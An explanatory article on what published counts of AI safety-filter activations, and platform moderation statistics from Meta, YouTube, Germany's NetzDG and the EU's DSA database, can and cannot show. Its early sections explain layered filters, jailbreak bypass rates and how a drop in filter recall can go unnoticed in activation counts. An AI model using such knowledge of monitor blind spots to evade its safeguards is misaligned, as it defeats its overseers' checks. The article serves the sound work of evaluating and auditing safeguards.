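# What disclosures about safety filter activations can show about a deployed AI model

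## What a safety filter does and what counting its activations leaves out

A safety filter, also called a classifier, is an automated system that runs alongside an AI model, sorts requests or responses into permitted and forbidden, and can block, reroute or flag the forbidden ones. Companies that offer large language models to the public use these filters against particular kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. An activation, or trigger, occurs each time a filter puts something in its target category. Some developers publish how often their filters activate, how many accounts they ban and how well their safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. Readers tend to treat these figures as evidence of how safe a model is.

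In *Second Key Update*, part of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judged that the real-world effectiveness of current safeguards remained uncertain, partly because the field had few shared metrics for it. Activation counts are an obvious candidate, since the software can log every activation, but the difficulty is what they include.

### The layers around a deployed model

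Developers put several imperfect safeguards in sequence, so that one may catch what another lets through. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help breaking into a company's payroll system. The first safeguard is access control. The user may need an account, and the developer may reserve some abilities for customers it has vetted. The developer can count applications and rejections at this stage.

The request then passes through the filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the company's most capable models, describes two stages of filtering for cybersecurity. A probe, which is a small classifier attached to the model's internal computations, screens all traffic and escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the escalated traffic, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block it. A developer could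 therefore count either escalations or blocks, and the two counts can differ greatly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a two-stage system at Anthropic in which about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. They had set that stage to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations when it ran alone. A developer could truthfully describe such a system as activating on one request in ten or on roughly one in a thousand.

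If the filters let the payroll request through, the model may still decline it, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. The refusal is ordinary text that triggers no filter, so the activation count does not include it. To count refusals, the developer has to run another classifier over the responses.

If the model starts to answer, a filter can check the response as it appears and cut it off. Anthropic bills customers differently for requests blocked before any output and those blocked partway through the response, so these are also separate events in its records. After a block, the user may see a refusal message or, with Claude Fable 5, an answer from a less capable model, called a fallback.

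Other safeguards work after the conversation. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, which a filter that checks a single exchange can miss. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, and human reviewers work alongside them. For biology, OpenAI says that a block also triggers an automated review, that staff examine the case when needed, and that it can suspend the account for misuse. A developer with this process can count cases reviewed, cases confirmed and accounts suspended. None of these logs show what the user went on to do with an answer.

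The unit of counting matters as much as the stage. Someone who rewords a blocked request twenty times in one sitting produces twenty activations, but only one affected session and one affected account. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 was a share of sessions, so readers can't compare it with another company's share of requests unless they know how many requests a session contains.

### Activations, bypasses and failures

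A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A failure is harm that results from using the model, whether or not a filter activated. Activations, bypasses and failures are easy to confuse, and a count of one is a poor guide to the others.

A user can bypass a filter without causing a failure. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks includes a hypothetical user who tricks a present-day model into finding Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw disclosed in 2021. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the trick gives an attacker nothing new and gets the lowest grade. Failures can also occur without a bypass if an attacker asks only for things the filter permits and assembles the pieces elsewhere.

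An activation can also be counted when the filter failed to prevent harm. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out that a monitor may flag misuse only after the damage is done, such as when an AI agent has already sent stolen data to a thief. Repeated attempts make the count even harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. If a filter blocks an attacker nine times but misses the tenth attempt, the developer's total includes the nine blocks but not the successful attack.

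### Four kinds of outcome

Every item that a filter examines falls into one of four cells.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Three rates follow from the table:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the filter flags.
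- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the filter flags.

The activation count is TP + FP, the top row added together. It contains no information about how the row divides, and none about the bottom row, where the missed harm is. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, links the count to the three rates:

activations = recall × harmful requests + false positive rate × harmless requests

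Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use this relation at the image-sharing platform Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They estimate prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules, whether or not a filter caught it. They note that when violations are rare, the false positive rate dominates the result and recall hardly matters. If one item in a thousand is a violation, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

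### A worked example

A service that handles 1,000,000 requests a day might receive 100 harmful ones. A filter with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate would flag 90 of those and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, for a total of about 5,090 activations. Its precision would be 90 / 5,090, or just under 1.8%. The other ten harmful requests would get past the filter, though the model might still refuse some of them.

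Suppose recall then halves to 45%, perhaps because a new bypass has spread among attackers. The filter now catches 45 harmful requests and misses 55, up from 10. Daily activations fall from 5,090 to about 5,045, a drop of less than 1%. Chance alone would move a daily count of this size by about 70 in either direction (the square root of 5,090), so nobody would notice the change from one day to the next. It might show in a monthly average, provided that the users, the traffic and the filter's settings all stayed the same.

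Doubling the number of harmful requests to 200 in the million hardly changes the count either. With recall back at 90%, the filter fires about 5,180 times, an increase of under 2%. Raising the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.509% would increase the count by the same amount.

An outsider could estimate the number of harmful requests from the count, but in the worked example they would need to know the filter's error rates with implausible accuracy. The standard method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, subtracts the false positive rate from the overall flag rate, then divides by recall minus the false positive rate. The result is the share of requests that are harmful. Dobi and colleagues apply this correction when labelling errors become large enough to matter. If the outsider believed the false positive rate was 0.49% instead of 0.5%, the formula would give about 212 harmful requests a day,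 more than double the true number. At 0.51%, it would give a negative number.

Stefan Axelsson set out this arithmetic in 2000 for systems that detect network intrusions, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still had no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. Recent measurements on AI systems fit the pattern. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector that scored a respectable 0.879 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision, the share of its alerts that were true, was 7.6% with the study's usual mix of harmless cases, 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when they were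 all difficult.

Precision figures from laboratory tests are therefore a poor guide to precision in real traffic. On a test set that is half harmful, the filter in the worked example would have a precision of 99.4%. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in real traffic but common in the benchmarks built to study it, which distorts precision and any score that depends on precision. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) nonetheless recommends precision and recall for detecting rare events, which is sound advice if the base rate in the test data resembles the real one.

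Recall on live traffic is the figure a reader would most want, but it is hard to measure. In the worked example, the filter missed 10 harmful requests among the roughly 995,000 it did not flag. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would usually find none. Developers therefore tend to measure recall on collections of known harmful examples. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cyber filters reached the ceiling of its own test of this kind. That result is useful, but an attacker trying to evade the filter may get past it much more often than the test examples do.

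This depends on harmful requests being few compared with false positives. If 1% of the traffic were harmful, halving recall would cut activations by about a third, and the count would give a useful warning. A filter with very few false positives also makes a drop in recall easier to detect from the count. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on live traffic without blocking anything, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, or 500 in a million. If 90 of those 500 were true positives, halving recall would lower the count by 9%.

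### Why a count goes up

Activations can rise for at least four reasons: more attackers, more users, a stricter threshold or a wider definition of what the filter should catch. The table below applies each to the worked example. The stricter threshold raises recall to 95% and the false positive rate to 1%. The wider definition covers an additional 1,000 requests a day that the old rules allowed, and the filter catches 90% of them.

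| Change | Harmful requests | Activations | Harmful requests missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5,090 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Twice as many attackers | 200 | 5,180 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 10% more users of every kind | 110 | 5,600 | 11 | 1.8% |
| Stricter threshold | 100 | 10,090 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Wider definition | 1,100 | 5,980 | 110 | 16.5% |

Doubling the number of attackers changes the count least, even though it is the change that matters most for safety. The last row also shows how much precision depends on the rules, because precision rises ninefold while the filter stops no more of the original 100 harmful requests than before.

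When a model gains users, the mix of users usually changes too, and that alone can change the number of activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured a false positive rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. At those rates, a thousand students asking one easier question each would cause about 15 activations, and a thousand specialists asking one harder question each would cause about 260, even if none of them were attackers.

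Developers change filter thresholds deliberately. Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that its filters block anyway to miss fewer dangerous ones. It chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable at cyberattacks. A resulting rise in activations would reflect the company's caution about the model and would be weak evidence about its users.

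Activation counts can also change because the developer redefines what a filter covers. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules defining what its biology filter covers, setting out permitted uses in detail, and retrained the filter on them. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Someone who saw only the count might have inferred that most people seeking to make biological weapons had stopped trying, or that the filter had broken.

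The number of activations can fall even as protection improves. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05%, less than a seventh of the 0.38% for the system that Sharma and colleagues had described a year earlier. The newer system was also harder to attack. It was the most robust of the designs the team tested, and in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found one technique that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Anthropic staff produced both sets of figures, and the two flag rates come from different periods of traffic, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

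### Three tests for a published metric

The problems with activation counts suggest three tests for any figure that a developer publishes about its safeguards.

Outsiders usually cannot verify a raw activation count, because they lack the traffic, the threshold and the detailed rules behind it. Developers can allow outside checking without publishing all of these. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that third parties either gather evidence about a safeguard themselves or assess the developer's evidence, and it accepts that some details are too commercially sensitive to share with everyone involved.

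A metric is valid if it tracks actual safety. The activation count in the worked example fails this test badly. It barely changes when misses rise fivefold, yet it doubles when a stricter threshold stops five more harmful requests. Even a fully verifiable metric can be invalid. An auditor could confirm that a filter fired exactly 5,090 times, and the reader would still know nothing about the 10 requests it missed.

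A developer can very easily game an activation count, improving the figure without improving safety. It can choose whether to count escalations or blocks, and requests or sessions, and it can adjust the filter's threshold shortly before the reporting period. It can also present either a rise or a fall as an improvement, by describing a high count as vigilance or a low one as consideration for legitimate users.

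## Meta, YouTube and Germany's reporting law: removals, proactive rates and prevalence

Social media companies have published figures about their filters since about 2018, and leaks, regulators and the companies' own corrections have since shown how reliable those figures are. Facebook, whose parent company took the name Meta in 2021, issued its first Community Standards Enforcement Report in May 2018, covering six kinds of forbidden content. By the end of 2021 the report covered 14 policy areas on Facebook and 12 on Instagram. Google publishes a similar report for YouTube. Both companies state how much content they removed, how much of that they found without a user report, and how much of what people saw broke the rules.

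### Removal counts

Meta's "content actioned" count includes content it removes, photos it covers with a warning and accounts it disables. For the last quarter of 2021, Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) gives 17.4 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook, 1.2 billion pieces of spam and 1.7 billion fake accounts.

These totals depend heavily on the counting rules. If Meta takes down a Facebook post with four photos, it counts the post and each photo, for a total of five pieces of content. The same post on Instagram counts as one. Posts that Meta blocks before they appear and fake accounts it stops at sign-up don't count, so a filter that acts earlier makes the total smaller.

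Removal counts also don't come with the number of items that could have been removed. Google's *Transparency Report* lists about 2.9 million removed YouTube videos uploaded from India and 0.9 million from the United States. Without the number of uploads from each country, readers can't tell whether Indian uploaders break the rules more often or there are just more of them.

Some changes in the counts have purely technical causes. In early 2025 Meta acted on less organised-hate content on Facebook because of a bug, and on more spam on Instagram because it had adjusted its detection, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). A few months later YouTube began counting each terminated channel only once, even if it had broken several rules, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Both companies disclosed these causes, but in notes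 separate from the charts.

### The proactive rate and the leaked estimates

The proactive rate is the share of content Meta acted on that the company found before any user reported it. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) put the rate for hate speech at over 97%, up from 23.6% when the company first published it. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, was responding to a leak that seemed to contradict this improvement.

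Frances Haugen, a data scientist who had left Facebook that May, had copied tens of thousands of internal documents, and her lawyers used them in complaints to the US financial regulator. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes two of the documents. According to one, Facebook acted against about 2% of hate speech. According to the other, the company was deleting less than 5% of the hate speech posted, and that estimate was optimistic.

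A Wall Street Journal report, partly reprinted by Fox Business as *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, described similar estimates as shares of views. A senior engineer wrote in mid-2019 that automated systems removed posts that accounted for 2% of hate speech views. In March 2021 another team estimated 3% to 5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. A share of posts and a share of views can differ widely, because a few posts attract most of the views, but every estimate for hate speech was in the low single digits.

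The 97% and the 3% can both be true because they have different denominators:

proactive rate = removals found before a user report / all removals

share removed = all removals / all hateful posts

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 hateful posts in a quarter. The platform removes 30,000 of them, and its filters found 29,100 of those before anyone complained. The proactive rate is 97% and the share removed is 3%. The 970,000 posts still online have no effect on the proactive rate.

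A platform can also raise its proactive rate by neglecting user reports. The table starts from a different mix, with a third of removals coming from user reports, and keeps the number of hateful posts at a million.

| | Found by filters | Found through reports | Proactive rate | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | 10,000 | 66.7% | 3.0% |
| Platform stops reviewing most reports | 20,000 | 1,000 | 95.2% | 2.1% |
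| Filters and report review both find ten times as much | 200,000 | 100,000 | 66.7% | 30.0% |

Ignoring most complaints raises the proactive rate by nearly 30 percentage points, while a tenfold improvement in enforcement leaves it unchanged. Facebook seems to have done something like ignoring complaints. According to the Journal's documents, in about 2019 it cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This inflated the apparent success of its technology in the public statistics.

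Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He also objected to judging Facebook by removals alone, because the company limits the reach of suspected violations when it isn't confident enough to delete them. That is a fair objection to using the leaked percentages as a measure of overall protection. But it doesn't address what the proactive rate leaves out, and seven months later Meta still described that rate as an indicator of how effectively it detects violations.

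YouTube's public wording was easy to misread in the same way. In April 2021, YouTube said in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* that automated flagging detected "94% of all violative content" on the platform. In its reporting under the EU's code on disinformation, Google describes the published data as covering removals that automated means detected first. The 94% would then be a share of removals and, like Meta's figure, would exclude violating content that was never removed.

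### Prevalence: sampling what people see

A company estimates prevalence by sampling what its users see. Facebook (2018) chose to count views because a hateful post seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than one seen ten times in half an hour. Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

Meta draws a sample of views and has at least two reviewers label each item, with a third to settle disagreements. It then divides the estimated number of violating views by the estimated total. For hate speech on Facebook in late 2021, this prevalence was 0.02% to 0.03%, or two to three views per 10,000. The sample came from the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for over 90% of views and did not cover every language. A global average can also hide a serious local problem. According to one of Haugen's documents, much anti-Muslim content in India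 went unflagged because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers.

Rare violations are difficult to sample. For terrorist propaganda, Meta published only an upper bound of 0.05% of Facebook views. YouTube deals with rarity by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes how it calculates its version of prevalence, the violative view rate. A classifier scores each video for risk, and YouTube sorts the views into five groups by score. It samples each group separately and has trained people judge the videos. Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrates the method with hypothetical numbers:

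| Risk group | Share of all views | Violation rate | Views sampled per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low | 10% | 0.50% | 828 |
| Middle | 5% | 1.0% | 584 |
| High | 1% | 5.0% | 256 |
| No score available | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

Weighting each group's violation rate by its share of views gives an overall rate of 0.20%. The daily estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points under YouTube's design, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of 4,000 views. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 views to match YouTube's design.

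The classifier's mistakes don't bias the estimate. A harmful video that the classifier wrongly scores as safe goes into the lowest-risk group, where the sample can still include it. In Barnett's example, reviewers would find about one violation a day in that group. Each one would add almost 0.04 percentage points to the day's estimate, roughly ten times as much as a violation in the high-risk group. Daily figures are therefore noisy, but averaging over a quarter removes most of the noise. For early 2021, YouTube reported 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Dobi and colleagues apply the same principle at Pinterest, except that a language model labels the sampled items and the team checks its labels against a reference set.

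In a review that Google commissioned and paid for, Barnett called YouTube's method statistically sound. Barnett did not have access to the underlying data or code and did not evaluate the quality of the raters' work. The review's conclusion also gives the violative view rate as about 0.01%, but its table gives 0.18%.

Reviewers' false positives can distort a prevalence figure this small, just as a filter's can. If true prevalence is 0.2% and reviewers wrongly mark one in a thousand harmless views as violations, the measured figure will be about 0.3%. Training reviewers could eliminate that error, and the published figure would then fall by a third without any change in what users saw.

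The policy definition has a similar effect. Google's *Transparency Report* says that the violative view rate excludes spam and will rise if the guidelines expand to cover new types of content. A stricter gambling policy raised it slightly in early 2025. Narrower rules would lower the rate even if people watched the same videos.

Prevalence is still the strongest of the three metrics, because violating content that the filter misses raises it. Raising or lowering a filter's threshold changes prevalence only if it changes what users see. A company that wants to report lower prevalence without protecting users better has to change the rules, the labels or the sample. Outsiders can notice new rules, but they can rarely check the labels or the sample, because they cannot draw their own sample of views.

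Prevalence also gives little information about how well a filter works. Facebook's hate-speech prevalence was 0.05% of views in mid-2021. If removals had prevented only 4% of hate-speech views, prevalence without them would have been about 0.052%. A low figure can mean that the filters are good, that violations are rare to begin with, or that the company is demoting doubtful posts. Prevalence had nearly halved over the previous three quarters, and Rosen attributed a significant part of that fall to improved AI systems, including those that limit a post's distribution as well as those that delete it. The same limits apply to the prevalence estimates OpenAI has since published for certain sensitive ChatGPT conversations.

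### What outside reviewers checked

Facebook first asked an outside group of experts, the Data Transparency Advisory Group, whether its metrics were accurate and meaningful. The company gave the group confidential details of its sampling and labelling, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Rosen later said that the experts broadly agreed with the approach and recommended improvements. In its reply, *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), the company supported the spirit of the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for openness about content moderation, but cautioned that transparency through data and metrics has limits and risks.

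In 2022 the accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021. According to Meta (2022), the examination covered how Meta collected, processed, aggregated and disclosed the data. Meta calculates each metric at least twice by separate routes and investigates any difference above 0.1%. EY had access to the data and to dozens of employees, and concluded that the calculations were fairly stated and the internal controls suitably designed.

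EY expressly gave no opinion on Meta's enforcement policies or on how Meta identified, labelled and acted on violating content, and it did not examine Meta's written description of its methods. EY could therefore confirm that the 95.9% proactive rate for hate speech followed from Meta's records and definitions, but not that the labels behind the prevalence estimates were right. A filter that missed most hate speech could have passed the same examination. Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* introduced EY's findings for Meta with the principle that "no company should grade its own homework", but Meta was still assessing its own labelling.

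Academics have had less access. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reviews earlier research before examining the EU's database of moderation decisions. Urman and Makhortykh (2023) compared platforms' reports with the Santa Clara Principles and found that the reports gave aggregate statistics with little explanation of method, and that their scope varied greatly between companies. Trujillo and colleagues add that aggregate reports often leave out when platforms intervened, which matters because removing a post does little good once most of its audience has seen it.

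### Germany's complaint counts

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took effect in October 2017, requires large social networks to publish reports on how they handle complaints about content that is illegal under listed sections of the criminal code. Networks also have to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days.

Before the law, the German government relied on companies' voluntary promises, and the youth-protection organisation jugendschutz.net tested whether they kept them. In 2016 and early 2017, it reported illegal posts through ordinary user accounts and counted how many the companies removed. According to the government's evaluation of the law, Bundesregierung (2020), YouTube deleted 90%, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. When the organisation reported the remaining posts under its own name, the companies removed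 almost all of them. Because the testers knew how many illegal posts they had reported, they could calculate a failure rate without any company data. However, the test measured only the response to complaints, so it could not show how much illegal content went unreported.

The complaint counts that the law required were much harder to interpret. Facebook had a special form for NetzDG complaints, separate from its usual button for reporting posts. Drabiniok (2019), in *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, explains that the form was hard to find and that many users reported illegal posts with the usual button instead. Facebook left those reports out of its NetzDG figures. Facebook's *NetzDG* (2019), published in July 2019, gives a total of 674 complaints.

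That same month Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over its report for the first half of 2018. It was the first fine for a social network since the full law had come into force, according to Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019). The Office found that Facebook had listed only a fraction of the complaints it received, partly because the report did not match Facebook's own Community Standards Enforcement Report. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Enforcing the German Network Enforcement Act* adds that the Office considered Facebook's count unrealistically low compared with those of other large networks. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Facebook disputed the finding, said the law lacked clarity and announced an appeal.

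The fine shows that a regulator can detect an implausible count by comparing it with other sources. It also shows that the design of a form can lower a company's count, whether or not the company intends it. A reader who trusted the count would have thought that Germans rarely saw anything illegal on Facebook. The Office's president, Friehe (2020), reported in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung am 17. Juni 2020* that by June 2020 the Office had opened about 1,440 proceedings under the law and imposed only this one fine, which was not yet final. A bill that year before the German parliament, the Bundestag, aimed to make the reports more informative and easier to compare.

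### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta loosened its enforcement in January 2025, which lets us see how each metric responds. The company kept searching proactively for illegal and severe violations but relied more on user reports for the rest. It switched off some error-prone automated systems, raised the thresholds for others and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It also relaxed its rules on hateful speech, so some posts that had counted as violations no longer did. This is a rough experiment because Meta made several changes at once and there was no comparison group.

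Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter, the fewest since 2018. Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter. The proactive rate also fell in several policy areas, which necessarily happens when a company chooses to wait for user reports.

Meta emphasised its mistakes instead. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 had been wrong, excluding large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and by its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) the reduction had passed 75%. R Street Institute's *Meta's bet on decentralized moderation could be working* treated the halving as promising. The digital rights group SMEX considered it a by-product of Meta looking for fewer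 violations, and the trade publication Social Media Today made the same point about the second-quarter figures.

The critics are right about the arithmetic, since a platform that removes half as much content with the same share of errors makes half as many mistakes. Settling the dispute requires precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta first published this figure in December 2025, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which put it at over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram worldwide. The December 2024 estimate implied 80% to 90%, so precision may have improved only modestly. If US precision had risen from 85% to 90%, for example, Meta would have had to remove over 60% less content to cut mistakes by 75%. The actual US figures could be better, but Meta has published only global ones.

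Even so, the precision figure is an improvement, because readers previously had to guess at errors from the number of posts Meta restored. In late 2021 Meta restored 293,000 pieces of hate speech on Facebook, or 1.7% of the number it had acted on that quarter, which would have suggested a far lower error rate than Meta later estimated. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company measures precision by having people relabel a sample of removed content. The measure covers most, but not all, enforcement actions, and it does not cover harmful posts that Meta left up.

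For those, the evidence is prevalence, which Meta described as largely unchanged in most areas. That counts against treating removals as a measure of safety, since removals fell steeply without a matching rise in what users saw. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was the clearest exception:

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
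| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new review procedures |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The later figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The measured share roughly tripled over about 18 months. Meta attributed an increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, so looser enforcement exposed users to more violent content, but it is unclear how much more because the biggest jump coincided with the change in labelling. Meta had reported a similar labelling effect in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), when better training for labellers raised the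 same metric.

In March 2026 Meta said its next reports would also use AI tools to measure prevalence. This change may also have affected the latest figure. If Meta had labelled one quarter's sample under both the old and new procedures and published both results, readers could have separated the change in measurement from the change in what people saw.

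## The EU's database of moderation decisions, checked against platforms' own reports

Meta and YouTube each published one set of figures, and outsiders had little to compare it with. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law adopted in 2022, requires large platforms to publish both a record of each moderation decision and a periodic report with totals. Researchers have compared the two and found that they often don't match.

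### Two accounts of the same decisions

When an online platform removes or restricts something a user posted, it must send the user a statement of reasons that gives the type of restriction, the legal or contractual grounds, the facts behind the decision and any use of automation. The platform also sends a copy, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023. Anyone can search or download the entries. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the database doesn't hold the moderated content itself, so a reader can see that a platform removed a post as hate speech but can't read the post to judge whether the decision was right.

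The other account is the transparency report, which most online services publish once a year, as some AI developers do. Platforms with more than 45 million EU users publish one at least every six months. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* says that formats and categories varied widely until standard templates took effect in July 2025. The first standardised reports came out in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025 for the largest platforms.

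The database and a platform's own report describe the same decisions, so an outsider can add up the database entries and compare the sum with the report's total. Germany's Federal Office of Justice used a similar comparison when it fined Facebook in 2019, but the EU's database lets anyone do it for every large platform. The comparison covers only decisions that a platform took, so a harmful post that a filter misses and nobody acts on appears in neither the database nor the report.

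### Comparing 630 million statements with the reports

Trujillo and colleagues collected all 630.27 million statements of reasons that eight of the largest social media platforms in the EU filed in the second half of 2025, and compared them with the platforms' standardised reports. Most of the statements concern "own-initiative" actions, which a platform takes without a government order or a formal notice of illegal content. Google includes removals that follow an ordinary user complaint about a breach of its rules in this category.

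The table gives the number of own-initiative actions, in millions, that the platforms based on their own terms and conditions.

| Platform | Database | Report | Database as share of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 107% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 48.98 | 48.25 | 102% |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 95% |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 91% |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 65% |
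| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 4% |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 3% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 | 29.95 | 0.6% |
| X | None | 20.87 | 0% |

The bottom four rows have the most striking ratios, but TikTok has the largest absolute gap. Its report includes 89.5 million more actions than the database, which is more than the gaps for LinkedIn, Snapchat, YouTube's user content and X combined.

Some entries may be missing for legitimate reasons. The Act doesn't require statements of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers much spam. A platform may also categorize the same decision differently in the database and in its own report. Snapchat filed about 1.76 million database entries as responses to formal notices of illegal content but listed only 2,961 such actions in its report. Even if all of those entries were own-initiative actions, they would account for less than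 a tenth of Snapchat's missing entries. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that companies produce their database entries and their reports through partly separate internal processes.

X, formerly Twitter, is the clearest case. On a quality scale they devised, Trujillo and colleagues gave its report 4.67 out of 5, among the highest scores of the eight, but gave its database entries the minimum score of 1. X filed roughly 218,000 entries, all about illegal content, and labelled almost all of them as synthetic media. According to these entries, X made practically every decision without automation and on the day the content was created, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. A reader of X's report alone would have had no reason to doubt its records.

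Platforms must file statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat generally filed on the day of the decision and YouTube a day later, but the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X, which filed almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period. TikTok had 36 days without any filings, and Pinterest had a gap of 16 days. Late filing can create a mismatch because decisions from December may not reach the database until January. But late filings from June partly offset this, and 17.6 days is only about a tenth of the half-year, so delay alone is unlikely to explain why a third of TikTok's reported actions are missing.

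The database and the platforms' own reports also differ on how much moderation is automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. Pinterest, LinkedIn and YouTube likewise reported far more automation than their database entries show. Anyone using the data to study filters could therefore conclude that the same platform's moderation is largely automated or largely manual, depending on the source.

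### YouTube's recall of 0.0015

The Act also requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that this wording was too vague. Accuracy literally means the share of items a filter classifies correctly, so when violations are rare, a filter can score highly by letting everything through. The Act also did not specify which items to test or who decides what counts as a violation, so a platform could choose whatever made it look best. Wei and colleagues argued for precision and recall instead, which show separately whether a platform removes too much or too little.

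The standard templates follow part of this advice. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires separate figures for accuracy, precision and recall, with an explanation of each, but doesn't give formulas or specify the test items. It requires all three "for automatically removed content", which is confusing for recall because recall also depends on content the filter did not remove.

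For user content in the second half of 2025, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892, a precision of 0.8635 and a recall of 0.0015. If all three figures describe the same set of items, they determine how many of those items break the rules:

share violating = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The numerator is the share of items that the filter gets wrong. The denominator is the number of errors for each violating item, counting both misses and false positives. For YouTube the result is 1.08%, or about 10,800 violating items in a million. The million items would divide as follows:

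| | Breaks the rules | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 3 |
| Not flagged | 10,798 | 989,183 |

The filter catches 16 violations and misses nearly 10,800, yet it classifies almost 99% of items correctly. If YouTube switched it off, the accuracy would still round to 0.9892. Precision doesn't reveal the problem either, because most of the 19 flagged items break the rules.

YouTube's recall figure of 0.0015 is implausibly low as the share of violating videos that its automated systems find, so it probably describes something narrower or different. YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos worldwide in the same six months, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. If automated systems had found only half of those, a recall of 0.0015 would imply almost 7 billion violating videos. At a violation rate of 1.08%, YouTube would have about 640 billion videos in total.

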